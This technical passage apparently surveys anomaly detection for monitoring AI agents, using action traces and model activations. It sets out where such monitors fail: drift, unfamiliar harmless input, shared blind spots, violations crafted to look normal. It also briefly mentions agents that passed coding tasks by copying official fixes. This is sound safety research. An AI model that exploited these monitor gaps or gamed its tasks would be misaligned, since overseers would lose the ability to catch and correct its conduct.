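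The algorithms need $\tau$, or $C$ and $\gamma$, in advance, but an operator who has never seen the violation can't measure how far it lies from normal conduct. The theorems are also optimistic because they treat violations as random draws, not as actions an AI chose in order to look normal.

### A perfect model of normal conduct is not enough either

Perhaps a better model of normal conduct could make up for not knowing the violations. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it can't, even if the model gives the exact density of normal data. They start from the principle that an ideal detector's verdict shouldn't depend on how someone writes the data down, provided that both versions contain the same information. Densities violate this principle. If an invertible function $f$ turns a feature $x$ into $z = f(x)$, the new density is

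$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

so the density falls where $f$ stretches the scale and rises where $f$ squeezes it. The earlier choice between recording minutes and recording their logarithm is a mild example.

A more drastic example uses the number of records the agent opens, rescaled so that it follows a standard bell curve with density $\varphi$. The cumulative distribution function $\Phi(x)$ is the share of normal sessions with a value of at most $x$. Suppose the shop stores $z = \Phi(x)$, which is the session's percentile rank written as a fraction. For any $z$ between 0 and 1,

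$$P(Z \le z) = P\left(X \le \Phi^{-1}(z)\right) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(z)\right) = z$$

which is the uniform distribution. The density formula agrees: the derivative of $\Phi$ is $\varphi$, so the new density is $\varphi(x)/\varphi(x) = 1$ everywhere.

On the original scale, a session four standard deviations above average has a density of 0.00013, about 3,000 times lower than the 0.399 of an average session. On the percentile scale, the two sessions are at 0.99997 and 0.5, and both have a density of 1. A typicality test fails too, because every session's surprisal is 0, which equals the entropy. Percentile ranks are a common way to store data and lose no information here, but a density-based detector that uses them gives every session the same score.

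Only about one normal session in 32,000 ranks as high as 0.99997, but the same share falls into an equally narrow band around 0.5. To treat the top band as more suspicious than the middle one, the shop has to assume that violations involve many records, and it may well have reason to.

Le Lan and Dinh also show that, for almost any ranking of cases, some invertible change of coordinates produces densities with exactly that ranking. With two or more features, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal case and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution the same. A designer who transforms the data into a perfect bell curve therefore can't be sure that the outliers end up in its tails.

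They concede that designers rarely choose coordinates to confuse a detector, but argue that coordinates come from sources nobody picked with anomalies in mind, such as camera settings. They construct an image of near-black pixels with a few white ones. The white pixels have nearly the same value, so their density is as high as that of the black ones. The density-based methods flag a rare shade of dark grey instead of the white pixels.

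The proof covers only continuous features. Discrete events such as tokens have probabilities, which don't change if someone relabels the events. But the designer still decides which events count as the same. If half of an agent's actions are refunds and the log splits them evenly among 500 reason codes, each code has a probability of 0.1%. An action that makes up 1% of the log then looks more normal than any particular refund.

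### Image models as a historical case

The failure that Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 for house numbers also occurred with other images and networks. When they trained Glow on pictures of clothing, it rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing pictures held back from training. The digits averaged 1.833 bits per pixel value and the clothing 2.958, where fewer bits means more likely. House numbers were also rated more likely than the familiar images when the training data were celebrity faces or ImageNet, a large photo collection. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, failed in the same way on clothing and digits and on the original pair of datasets.

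Researchers have since proposed several explanations. Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap in a simplified version of Glow by where the two datasets lie, how much they vary and how the model's density curves. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* instead argues that such networks largely learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, and little about the subject of the training images. Changing the network's architecture could make it learn more about the subject.

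Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, offer typicality as a possible explanation. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject it and blame errors in the fitted density. They assume that the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that assumption, since even slight random noise in the pixels would make every image possible under both distributions.

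*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) addresses why these models never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign such high likelihoods. Probability is roughly density times volume, so a very dense region can still produce almost no samples if it is thin enough. Suppose 99% of a model's samples fall on a sheet 0.001 units thick and 1% fall on a thread 0.001 units wide and thick, and each has a spread of 1 unit along its other directions. The density at the centre of the thread is then about ten times that at the centre of the sheet.

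Kamkari and colleagues argue that simple images lie in regions with few dimensions because they vary in fewer ways. This would explain why the failure occurs when a model trained on complex images is given simpler unfamiliar ones, but not the reverse. Their detector accepts an image only if its density is high and the region around it has enough dimensions. They say their account is compatible with the one about neighbouring pixels, which helps explain why the model assigns high density to those simple images.

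### The choice of score is a guess about violations

Le Lan and Dinh discuss a score that avoids the coordinate problem, the ratio $p_{\text{normal}}(x)/p_{\text{background}}(x)$. Stretching the scale divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But the designer has to supply the background density, which is an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

A plain density score relies on the same kind of assumption, though an unstated one, because it equals this ratio with a constant background. The constant background means that violations are assumed to be spread evenly over whatever scale the designer chose. On the percentile scale, normal sessions are spread evenly too, so the score was useless there. Other scores rely on other assumptions, for instance that violations lie far from the reference cases or that they confuse a classifier.

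These guesses can hold for one kind of outlier and fail for another. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared detectors using small photos of animals and vehicles as the normal data. Eight detectors distinguished these photos from images of house numbers with an AUROC above 0.98. When the outliers were celebrity faces, four of the eight scored only between 0.78 and 0.89, including one that uses Mahalanobis distance, which fell from 0.993 to 0.796. Testing only on house numbers would have given no reason to prefer the other four.

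The four that stayed above 0.98 had all trained on extra images that stood in for outliers. They are not anomaly detectors in the strict sense, but their results suggest that training on a broad guess about outliers can help a detector catch kinds that the designer didn't specify. The guess can also be too narrow. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) found that methods trained on distorted versions of the normal images failed on certain sets of outliers.

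### When a broad guess beats a list

An anomaly detector can therefore cover violations that nobody has described individually, provided that they differ from normal activity in the ways its designers expected. Suppose the shop's list forbids deleting backups, emailing passwords and paying refunds above a limit. A detector that tracks every tool call, recipient and amount might also flag fifty small refunds to one account, or an agent that edits its own permissions, as long as normal refund sessions rarely contain either.

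The detector can be worth having even if it catches a smaller share of violations than the list does. Suppose the list describes 60% of the violations that occur and catches 95% of those, or 57% of the total. A detector that catches only a fifth of the undescribed violations adds 8 percentage points. If the list describes just 10% of violations, it catches 9.5% of the total and the same detector adds 18 points. The operator doesn't know which case applies because it can't count the violations it hasn't thought of.

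A detector can catch a violation that nobody has described only if its features measure something the violation changes and few normal sessions have similar feature values. The reference set also needs to be large enough that most new normal sessions resemble something in it. Otherwise the operator has to raise the threshold to limit false alarms, and the detector misses some violations it would have caught.

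A list of known violations works better than an anomaly detector when a violation resembles common conduct. If someone knows that a certain kind of export is dangerous, they can flag every export of that kind, however common, and accept the false alarms.

The list and the detector may also share blind spots, because the same people often design both. If it never occurred to them that an email's recipient matters, neither the list nor the detector will cover the recipient. Testing the detector on violations its designers had in mind would not reveal these blind spots. A fairer test uses violations that other people come up with after the designers have finalized the features and the score.

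## How well do detectors that watch an agent's actions work?

Few researchers have tested detectors that watch agents on violations that other people devised after the detector's design was final. Most have used anomalies they inserted into sessions themselves, or sessions in which the agent failed its task. Detectors do very well in some of these tests and little better than guessing in others. Much of the difference comes from what the detectors had to find.

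### Turning a session into data

The basic method was already in use in the 1990s. The computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and her co-authors recorded the system calls (requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) that ordinary programs made. They stored the short sequences of calls that occurred in normal use, then checked later runs for sequences that were not in the store. A detector for agents can do the same with tool calls.

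The designer has to decide what to record about each tool call. The minimum is the tool's name. The arguments, which are the inputs the agent gives the tool, show which file it opened or whom it emailed. The time of each call can reveal that an agent is working at an odd hour or unusually fast. The designer can keep the calls as a sequence or turn them into a graph, in which an arrow connects two tools if the agent called one directly after the other.

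In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce each message in a session to one symbol, usually the tool's name or the kind of message. Twelve public collections of sessions needed only 6 to 42 symbols each. The researchers then build an automaton, a graph with one state per symbol plus a starting state, and count how often each symbol directly follows each other symbol.

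Looking only at neighbouring pairs makes sense because whole sessions rarely repeat. Of 2,000 sessions of SWE-agent, a coding agent, 82% took a path through the automaton that no other session took, so a detector that required an exact match with a past session would flag most harmless sessions. But nearly all the pairs in new sessions were familiar, and across the twelve collections the automata could follow at least 99.7% of the steps. They also rejected almost every session whose steps the researchers had shuffled.

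This summary omits details such as where an upload went. The automaton also accepts any familiar session that ends early, because stopping creates no new pairs.

### An example with tool calls

Suppose a coding agent usually reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and commits the change, which means saving it to the project's history. In the reference set, 60% of reads lead directly to an edit, 80% of edits to a test and 50% of tests to a commit. With natural logarithms, the mean surprisal of these three transitions is

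$$\frac{-\ln 0.6-\ln 0.8-\ln 0.5}{3}=\frac{0.511+0.223+0.693}{3}\approx 0.48$$

In another session, the agent uploads a file after running the tests instead of committing the change. It has never done this in the reference set, so a plain count would give the upload a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. Cho and colleagues avoid this by adding one to every count. With 980 tests on record and 20 possible next actions, the upload gets a probability of (0 + 1)/(980 + 20), or 0.001, and the mean becomes

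$$\frac{0.511+0.223+6.908}{3}\approx 2.55$$

That is easy to spot. But if the same upload happens in a 100-step session and the other 99 steps are as ordinary as the first three, the mean is only about 0.54. A harmless session would score the same if 14 of its steps had a probability of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.8. Defenders therefore also score short windows or use the highest single-step score. A three-step window that ends with the upload still averages 2.55, and the highest single-step score is still 6.91, however long the session is. But a harmless new action, such as the first use of a new spelling checker after a test, would also get a probability of 0.001 and raise both scores just as much.

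### Inserted attacks and misplaced steps

Detectors get some of their best results on agents that follow a fairly fixed workflow. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns such a workflow from normal sessions. It reads the logs of a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it doesn't need access to the model or its instructions. It works out which tools come before others and splits each session into short units. A language model then summarises which inputs normally lead to which action, for example that the agent chooses the orthopaedics department for knee or arm pain.

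The detector raises an alarm if a new session contains a unit that never occurred in the normal sessions. If all the units are familiar, it checks whether the inputs fit the summary. This check should catch an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if the agent called its tools in the usual order.

Liu and colleagues tested this kind of detector on two agents they had built, one for directing patients in a clinic and one for company purchasing. Each agent had 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half had a familiar order but the wrong content. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The best scores were 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent. With the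 weakest of the five language models they tried, the scores fell to 0.814 and 0.739.

In the best clinic result, the detector caught 96.3% of the abnormal sessions, and the published precision and accuracy imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%. The same language model without the learned workflow had an F1 of 0.850, which is good evidence that the workflow helps. But the researchers chose abnormal sessions that broke either the order or the content, the two things their detector checks. An agent that looked up a patient for no reason, but in the usual order and with sensible inputs, would probably pass both checks.

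The detector was also tested at a technology company, on a production agent that searches for security flaws in five fixed stages. It flagged 132 of 140 inserted anomalies in the order of calls (94.3%). In one case, the agent wrote its report before running the verification that the report was supposed to describe. Using a production agent makes this test more realistic than the simulated ones. However, the 140 anomalies were again departures from a known order, and the 94.3% detection rate comes without a false-alarm rate.

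Many agents have no fixed workflow, so a detector has to judge whether the steps suit the particular task. *Trajectory Guard* describes a detector that does this with two small neural networks. One turns the task description into a list of 128 numbers. The other reads the steps in order, compresses them into a second list of 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the steps from it. Training brings the two lists together when the steps belong to the task and pushes them apart when the steps come from a different task. The detector can therefore react both to a plan that doesn't fit the task and to a sequence that makes no sense on its own. Training on both goals gave an F1 of 0.92 on held-out sessions, compared with 0.82 for task fit alone and 0.75 for rebuilding alone.

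For the main test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into normal sessions, such as closing the music app halfway through a request about music charts. The detector had an F1 of 0.88 on plans written as plain-language commands and 0.94 on structured tool calls. Its false-alarm rates, inferred from the published figures, were roughly 10% and 4%. Standard detectors that averaged the steps first had an F1 of at most 0.69, as expected if averaging hides single steps. The new detector still did worse on long sessions, with an F1 of 0.87 for those with more than ten steps compared with 0.96 for those with two to five.

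*Trajectory Guard* trained its networks only on 5,752 normal sessions. But it set its detection threshold using a second set of sessions, into which GPT-5 had inserted faults the same way as in the test sessions, so the kind of fault in the test was not completely new to the system.

The detector also flagged 86% of 3,802 sessions from RAS-Eval, a benchmark of security attacks on agents, and 92% of 184 failed sessions from groups of agents. Both collections contain only abnormal sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The detector may also have flagged some sessions just because they came from an unfamiliar source, a problem that *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* describes for images. Testing the detector on normal sessions from the same two sources would show whether it did.

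### Failed tasks

Failed tasks are easier to collect than violations because a program can often check the outcome. Cho and colleagues tested a label-free score on two collections of coding sessions. The score combines how often a session makes unfamiliar transitions, how much it uses each state, where it ends, how much it loops and how long it is. Its AUROC for distinguishing failed sessions from successful ones was 0.747 on SWE-agent and 0.653 on SWE-smith, a synthetic collection.

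Unfamiliar transitions were of little use on their own, with an AUROC of 0.563 on SWE-agent and 0.406 on SWE-smith. The best single clue was how the session ended on SWE-agent (0.711) and the amount of looping on SWE-smith (0.679). On SWE-smith, looping alone did better than the combined score. Failing agents seem to have mostly done familiar things too often or stopped in the wrong place. The researchers built the automaton from both successful and failed sessions, so a familiar step is one that agents often take, whether or not it leads to success.

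All ten of the highest-scoring SWE-agent sessions had failed, but about 84% of all sessions in that collection failed, so ten picked at random would all be failures about 18% of the time. On SWE-smith, where about a quarter of sessions failed, only two of the ten highest-scoring ones did.

High failure rates can also inflate F1. A simple monitor for SWE-agent, which watches for looping and for sessions that visit few different states, had an F1 of 0.904, but flagging every session would have given 0.914. On average, the monitor raised its alarms about a third of the way through a session.

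Some failures barely show up in an agent's actions. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied an agent that serves simulated airline and shop customers in a test called τ-bench. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing the job, often by handing the customer over to a human. Only 66 of 596 failed sessions contained a step that made the task impossible to complete. An omission hardly changes the pattern of actions in a session, since the agent doesn't have to use an unusual tool or repeat itself.

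Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt two existing kinds of action-based detector and tested them on these sessions. One looks for repeated calls and repeated text, and had an AUROC of 0.670. The other builds a graph of tool calls from successful sessions, then measures what share of a new session's transitions are missing from the graph and how often the same tool is called twice in a row. It had an AUROC of 0.619. Counting the steps in a session did better than both, at 0.716. The first detector found no repeated calls in almost three quarters of the failed sessions. The original detectors might do somewhat better than these reconstructions, but they would also have no repeated calls to detect in those sessions.

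Length is also an unreliable sign of failure. Transcript length had an AUROC of 0.740 for the airline, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, but only 0.456 for the shop, where failed sessions were slightly shorter. Cho and colleagues found a similar reversal with loops. Failed SWE-agent sessions contained about twice as many loops as successful ones, but on WebArena, a test of web browsing, successful sessions had more. A detector that treats looping as suspicious would therefore rank WebArena sessions worse than chance.

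### Detectors that learn from labelled faults

Detectors trained on labelled faults often score higher, but they perform a different task. Cho and colleagues also trained a classifier on sessions labelled as successes or failures. Its AUROC was 0.799 on SWE-agent and 0.703 on SWE-smith, each about 0.05 above the label-free score. Its best result, 0.941, was on customer-service sessions for a telecoms company.

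*TrajAD* describes a small language model trained on about 60,000 sessions, half of them with a fault that the researchers had inserted. The faults are of three kinds: errors that make the task fail, redundant steps, and carrying on when the task is finished or impossible. Training raised the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty sessions from 70.4% to 81.8%. It improved the model's ability to find the faulty step much more, with correct answers in 54% of cases, up from 6% before training.

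The researchers also trained a version without any sessions from simulated physical tasks, such as cleaning objects in a house. It still scored 83.1% on those tasks, compared with 70.9% for the untrained model. The training carried over to a new type of task, but the three kinds of fault were the same as in training. For unmodelled actions, a more informative test would use familiar tasks and a kind of fault that was missing from the training data.

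### What the tests imply for unmodelled actions

Failed tasks are a poor substitute for unmodelled actions, because an agent can fail harmlessly or succeed by breaking the rules. The agents that copied official repairs out of a project's history completed their tasks, so a reference set of successful sessions would have included their cheating as normal conduct. Naagarajan and Streif build their reference set this way. This is sensible for finding failures, but an operator worried about cheating would need to check how the agent succeeded.

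Of the collections Cho and colleagues used to predict outcomes, only ATBench has labels for safe and unsafe sessions. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.894 on it, but its training data included labelled unsafe sessions. The attacks in RAS-Eval are probably the closest to unmodelled actions, since the detector's designer did not invent them, but that collection has no normal sessions. None of these results includes both a detection rate for violations the designer didn't anticipate and the corresponding false-alarm rate.

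The results suggest that a detector of this kind could catch an unmodelled action such as an agent with a fixed workflow suddenly calling its tools in a new order. A step unrelated to the task should also stand out, especially in a short session. An agent that skips a required check or misuses a familiar tool is much harder to catch, unless the detector records the detail that changed.

### Why normal conduct keeps changing

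What counts as normal for an agent can change whenever it gets a new kind of task, a new tool or a new underlying model, and these changes may come only hours or days apart. A mail server, by contrast, does much the same job every day until someone updates it.

Cho and colleagues ran sessions from one collection through an automaton built from another. On average, the automaton could follow at most about half of the steps, and the share it could follow perfectly separated foreign sessions from familiar ones. This could help catch an agent that strays into completely different work. But an operator who deliberately gives the agent a new job, or just renames its tools, would probably see alarms on nearly every session until the reference set covers the change.

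Changing the model may matter less, at least for the order of calls. One automaton built from four models' customer-service sessions accepted every step the models took, which suggests that the tools and tasks determine which action can follow which. The signs of failure depended more on the model. Classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.877 when trained and tested on the same model, and 0.786 when tested on a different one.

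A detector's accuracy can depend on who the agent is talking to. Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector that compares the text of an agent's messages with text from successful sessions. Its AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when another model did, although each test had its own reference set. The tests had only 21 and 13 successful sessions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The drop is still a reason not to trust a detector tested only with simulated users.

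Naagarajan and Streif also measured how an outdated reference set affects detection. They used a detector that reads the model's activations and changed only how randomly the agent chose its words. With the old reference set, this small change lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.818 to 0.793, and a new reference set brought it back to 0.814. They warn that a reference set does not stay valid when the agent changes, and they recommend calibrating each deployment separately and checking it periodically.

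AUROC can also hide the damage, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. In the refund shop, the innocent sessions scored 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, and the violations 3, 7, 12 and 20. Suppose an update makes the agent open three more customer records in every session. All the scores rise by 3, so their ranking and the AUROC of 0.8 stay the same. But with the threshold still at 6, three of the five innocent sessions now raise an alarm instead of one, so the false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 60%.

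One remedy is to keep adding recent sessions to the reference set, but if nobody checks them, the detector can start treating misconduct as normal. When failed sessions made up 30% of the reference set, the AUROC of the detector that compares messages fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The detector that Liu and colleagues built can learn new relationships between tools from new sessions but never removes old ones, so it would still pass a workflow that the company has abandoned. Starting again with only recent sessions would fix that, but rare legitimate jobs, such as a yearly stock-take, would then look abnormal.

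An operator could instead keep a separate reference set for each combination of task, tools and model, and rebuild it whenever one of them changes. But there may not be enough trustworthy sessions for every combination. Naagarajan and Streif tried several model families on τ-bench, and only one family succeeded often enough to supply a reference set.

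## How well do detectors that watch a model's internal activations work?

When an agent misuses a familiar tool, its recorded actions may look ordinary, but its activations, the numbers inside the model, might still be unusual. Researchers have therefore built anomaly detectors that read activations instead of tool calls. In tests published in 2026, these detectors often separated harmful text from familiar harmless text, though less well than a probe trained on labelled examples. They did much worse at separating harmful text from new kinds of harmless text.

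### What activations could add

Text alone can be a poor guide to what a model is doing because its wording can hide an instruction or an intention. *GAVEL* (2026), a paper on activation-based safety rules, gives this as a reason to look inside the model. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) includes tests on two small language models that other people had altered so that they could no longer refuse harmful requests. A detector fitted to 200 harmless prompts used the models' activations to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones about as well after the alteration as before. Its AUROC was 0.952 on one altered model, up from 0.950, and 0.937 on the other, down from 0.942.

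Activations can't contain more information than the text a model has processed, because the model computes them from that text. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes this as

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

where $A$ is the activations, $O$ is everything the monitor can observe, and $Y$ is whether a violation follows. In words, someone who has all of $O$ learns nothing more about $Y$ from $A$. This holds only if $O$ includes everything the model read. It also assumes that the monitor can extract whatever the text contains, which might take another large model. In practice, a small detector can reuse the interpretation that the monitored model has already computed, and it can do so before the model completes an action.

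### Why thousands of numbers are a problem

In many models with about 8 billion parameters, each list of activations has 4,096 entries. Suppose these entries are independent and have a variance of 1 in normal use. A normal list's squared distance from the average is then about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A violation that shifts five entries by three standard deviations each adds 45 to the expected squared distance. That is only half a standard deviation, so a detector that uses this distance has an AUROC of about 0.64.

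If the detector used just 50 entries, including the five that shift, the standard deviation would be 10 and the AUROC about 0.99. But nobody knows in advance which five entries an unmodelled action will change.

The entries in a real activation vector are far from independent. Mahalanobis distance accounts for their correlations, but with 4,096 entries it requires estimating about 8.4 million variances and covariances. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) argues that anomaly detection is still feasible because activations have a simpler structure than their length suggests.

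### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model seems to represent more concepts than its list of activations has entries. It appears to do this by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call *superposition*. Each entry then reflects many concepts.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input, but a sparse one expands it, for instance from 4,096 numbers to 16,384, which researchers call features. It then rebuilds the original list from the features. Training minimises

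$$\lVert a - D(E(a)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert E(a) \rVert_1$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, $E$ turns it into features and $D$ turns the features back into activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the features' values, which are never negative, and so pushes most of them to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. In some of the models that Chen and colleagues studied, an average input activated about 100 of the 16,384.

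People can often name what activates a feature. For example, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, show a feature that responds to terms about business acquisitions.

Chen and colleagues also rely on what they call *local sparsity*, the tendency of similar inputs to activate the same few features. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, 72 directions accounted for 90% of the variation in features across harmless inputs. Within groups of similar inputs, using only the features most often active in each group, the median was 22. A detector that compares an input with similar ones therefore has fewer directions to model.

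They also prove that having many features need not require vastly more data. One step in their method finds the features that are most often active. Suppose the least common feature it should keep is active 5 percentage points more often than the most common one it should drop. If a 5% chance of failure is allowed, the theorem's condition for this step requires about 45,000 reference cases for 16,384 features, and only about 47,000 for twice as many. But the theorem covers only how accurately the detector learns what harmless inputs look like. It doesn't cover whether unsafe inputs look different, which they say can't be settled by local sparsity.

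### From an activation to an anomaly score

For each model, the reference set was about 206,000 of its own answers. The researchers used 80% of them to fit their two detectors. The set included answers to maths problems, programming tasks, general instructions and harmless items from safety tests, as well as correct refusals of harmful requests.

The detector first takes the activations at one layer for the last token of each answer and converts them into features with a sparse autoencoder trained on harmless answers. It then uses the k-means algorithm to sort the reference answers into 50 to 200 clusters, so that each answer is close to the average of its cluster.

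Next comes the mask, a list of the features that count towards the score. The detector keeps the features that are active in the most reference answers, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model, and ignores the rest. Finally, it finds the cluster average closest to a new answer and adds up the differences:

$$A(x) = \sum_{j \in M} \left| z_j(x) - \mu_{c,j} \right|$$

Here $z_j(x)$ is the value of feature $j$, $\mu_{c,j}$ is its average in the closest cluster $c$, and $M$ is the mask. Suppose the mask keeps three features, whose averages in the cluster are (4, 0, 2) and whose values for the new answer are (4, 1, 9). The score is then 0 + 1 + 7 = 8.

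Most of that score comes from a feature that is also active in the harmless answers, but less strongly. In the experiments, too, harmless and unsafe answers within a cluster activated almost the same features from the mask, so most of the signal came from how strongly those features were active.

The more elaborate detector learns a separate mask for each cluster. For four of the six models, it also slightly adjusts the sparse autoencoder for each cluster that is large enough. Its score is the error in reconstructing the activations from the features that remain after masking.

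### The gap to a supervised probe

The unsafe test cases were toxic language, requests for harmful content, and attacks designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the two detectors had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained on labelled examples. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they detected between 26% and 72% of the unsafe cases, while the probe detected 90% to 96%. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, their AUROCs were 0.76 and 0.79.

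The table shows averages over the five larger models. A Gaussian mixture describes normal activations as several elliptical clouds instead of one.

| Method | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler detector (one mask for all clusters) | 0.90 | 47% |
| Elaborate detector (learned masks) | 0.91 | 62% |
| Gaussian mixture on raw activations | 0.90 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance on raw activations | 0.89 | 48% |
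| One-class support vector machine | 0.86 | 44% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.49 | 6% |
| Linear probe trained on labelled examples | 0.99 | 94% |

The probe has a large lead, partly because only the probe had learned from the kinds of unsafe material in the test.

The results support the claim that anomaly detection on activations is feasible. They are weaker evidence for Chen and colleagues' explanation, since two standard methods did about as well without a sparse autoencoder. The researchers suggest that any successful method exploits local sparsity, perhaps without being designed to. But a version of the simpler detector that kept each cluster's own most common features had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.90 for a single mask. If local structure were all that mattered, that version should have done better.

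The detectors were also sensitive to their settings. On Ministral 8B, the simpler detector had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters but about 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3 8B, its AUROC was 0.915 when the mask kept 200 features and 0.378 when it kept 50. Moving from layer 25 to layer 24 of Llama 3 8B, with the other settings unchanged, lowered the AUROC for detecting attacks from 0.956 to 0.799.

The researchers picked the layers by a rule of thumb, but they chose the numbers of clusters and features by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to compute. An operator without such examples might easily choose worse settings.

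### Unfamiliar but harmless material

In the main test, the harmless cases came from the same sources as the reference set. A real agent also gets harmless requests of kinds the reference set doesn't include, so Chen and colleagues added about 54,000 harmless cases from two new sources. One contains everyday situations and their possible continuations, and the other contains ordinary requests for help.

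The simpler detector's AUROC fell on all six models, to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of them it was below 0.5, which means the detector usually rated a random unsafe case as more normal than a random harmless one. At a threshold that gave 5% false alarms on familiar material, the false-alarm rate on the unfamiliar harmless material ranged from 12% to 92%.

Only part of the fall in AUROC comes from the new material. At the same threshold, the detector caught between 0% and 30% of the unsafe cases, which was a smaller share than in the main test for every model. Adding innocent cases from new sources can't change that share. It probably fell partly because this test pooled all the unsafe cases, while the main test gave its three categories equal weight. The false-alarm rates are therefore a better measure than AUROC of how the detector handles harmless novelty, and they were above 60% on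 four of the six models.

The researchers then calibrated the detector on labelled cases, using 1% of the unsafe ones (about 3,100), 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones (about 540) and half of the familiar harmless ones. Calibration replaces each anomaly score $s$ with $a_c s + b_c$, where $a_c$ and $b_c$ can differ between clusters. It can therefore change the ranking, for instance by moving all the cases in one cluster above those in another.

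After calibration, both detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on every model when tested on cases not used for calibration. The false alarm rate on the unfamiliar harmless material fell to 4.1% or less, and the detection rate rose to between 68% and 98%. Even about ten labelled cases of each kind helped a good deal, giving the simpler detector AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.89.

### Does a calibrated detector still cover unmodelled actions?

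Calibration works so well because different kinds of material end up in different clusters. Half of the unsafe cases were in two to nine clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless cases were in one to three others, so a few labels are enough to identify the suspicious clusters. But the labels cover particular kinds of unsafe material, so a detector calibrated with them is no longer strictly an anomaly detector. The test cases also came from the same sources as the labels.

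The detector may still catch some unmodelled actions, depending on which cluster they fall into. A new kind of violation would be easier to catch in a cluster that calibration had marked as suspicious than in one it had marked as harmless. In a cluster with no labelled examples, the detector falls back on an adjustment fitted to all the labels together. If the most unusual labelled cases were mostly harmless, as the AUROC of 0.27 suggests for one model, that adjustment could make cases look safer the more unusual they are.

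The AUROC of 0.96 doesn't show whether the detector can catch kinds of violation it wasn't calibrated on, because the calibration used labels from all three categories. A good way to find out would be to calibrate it only on toxic language and requests for harmful content, then test it on attacks.

An operator could also use only harmless examples, for instance by running the agent on new tasks under supervision and adding the sessions to the reference set. This avoids building in assumptions about particular violations, but it prevents false alarms only on the kinds of new work the operator included.

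Chen and colleagues do not recommend their method as a replacement for supervised safety systems, and they do not claim that it withstands attackers who know about the detector.

### Harmful prompts and unfamiliar topics

Llorente-Saguer used a much simpler detector. It takes the activations of 200 harmless prompts at one layer and finds the direction $c$ along which they vary most. The detector then measures the angle between a new prompt's activations $f(x)$ and that direction:

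$$\theta(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{f(x) \cdot c}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}\right)$$

The score rises with the number of standard deviations between this angle and the average for harmless prompts, in either direction. Counting both directions matters because harmful prompts can fall on either side of that average. In one Qwen3.5 model, harmless prompts had an average angle of 1.18 radians and harmful ones 1.80, a difference of 2.3 standard deviations. In a Qwen2.5 model, harmful prompts had the smaller average angle, 1.32 radians compared with 1.76 for harmless ones.

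Across six versions of the two models, the detector distinguished harmful from ordinary prompts with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964. The published precision implies false-alarm rates of about 7% to 13% when the detector catches 90% of harmful prompts. It separated harmful prompts perfectly from 250 harmless prompts that sound aggressive, with an AUROC of 1.

These models had fewer than a billion parameters, yet the AUROCs were far above the 0.76 and 0.79 that Chen and colleagues reported for a somewhat larger Qwen model. The test material probably explains much of the difference. The angles of the harmful prompts varied only a fifth to a ninth as much as those of the ordinary ones, and Llorente-Saguer suggests this is because the harmful prompts share a narrow template. The detector may therefore have recognised their wording rather than their harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer also used the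 harmful test prompts to choose the layer, though the AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between layers.

A detector can look for unfamiliar topics instead of harmful ones. To keep a specialised assistant within its subject, Shaheen and Mendelson fit their detector using only examples from that subject. For each layer, the detector averages the sparse autoencoder's features over the text, discards those common in all sorts of text and keeps the ten strongest. It then estimates how likely each feature in one layer is to accompany each feature in the layer before, and gives unlikely combinations a high anomaly score. This resembles the automaton for tool calls, except that the sequence runs through the model's layers instead of the steps of a session.

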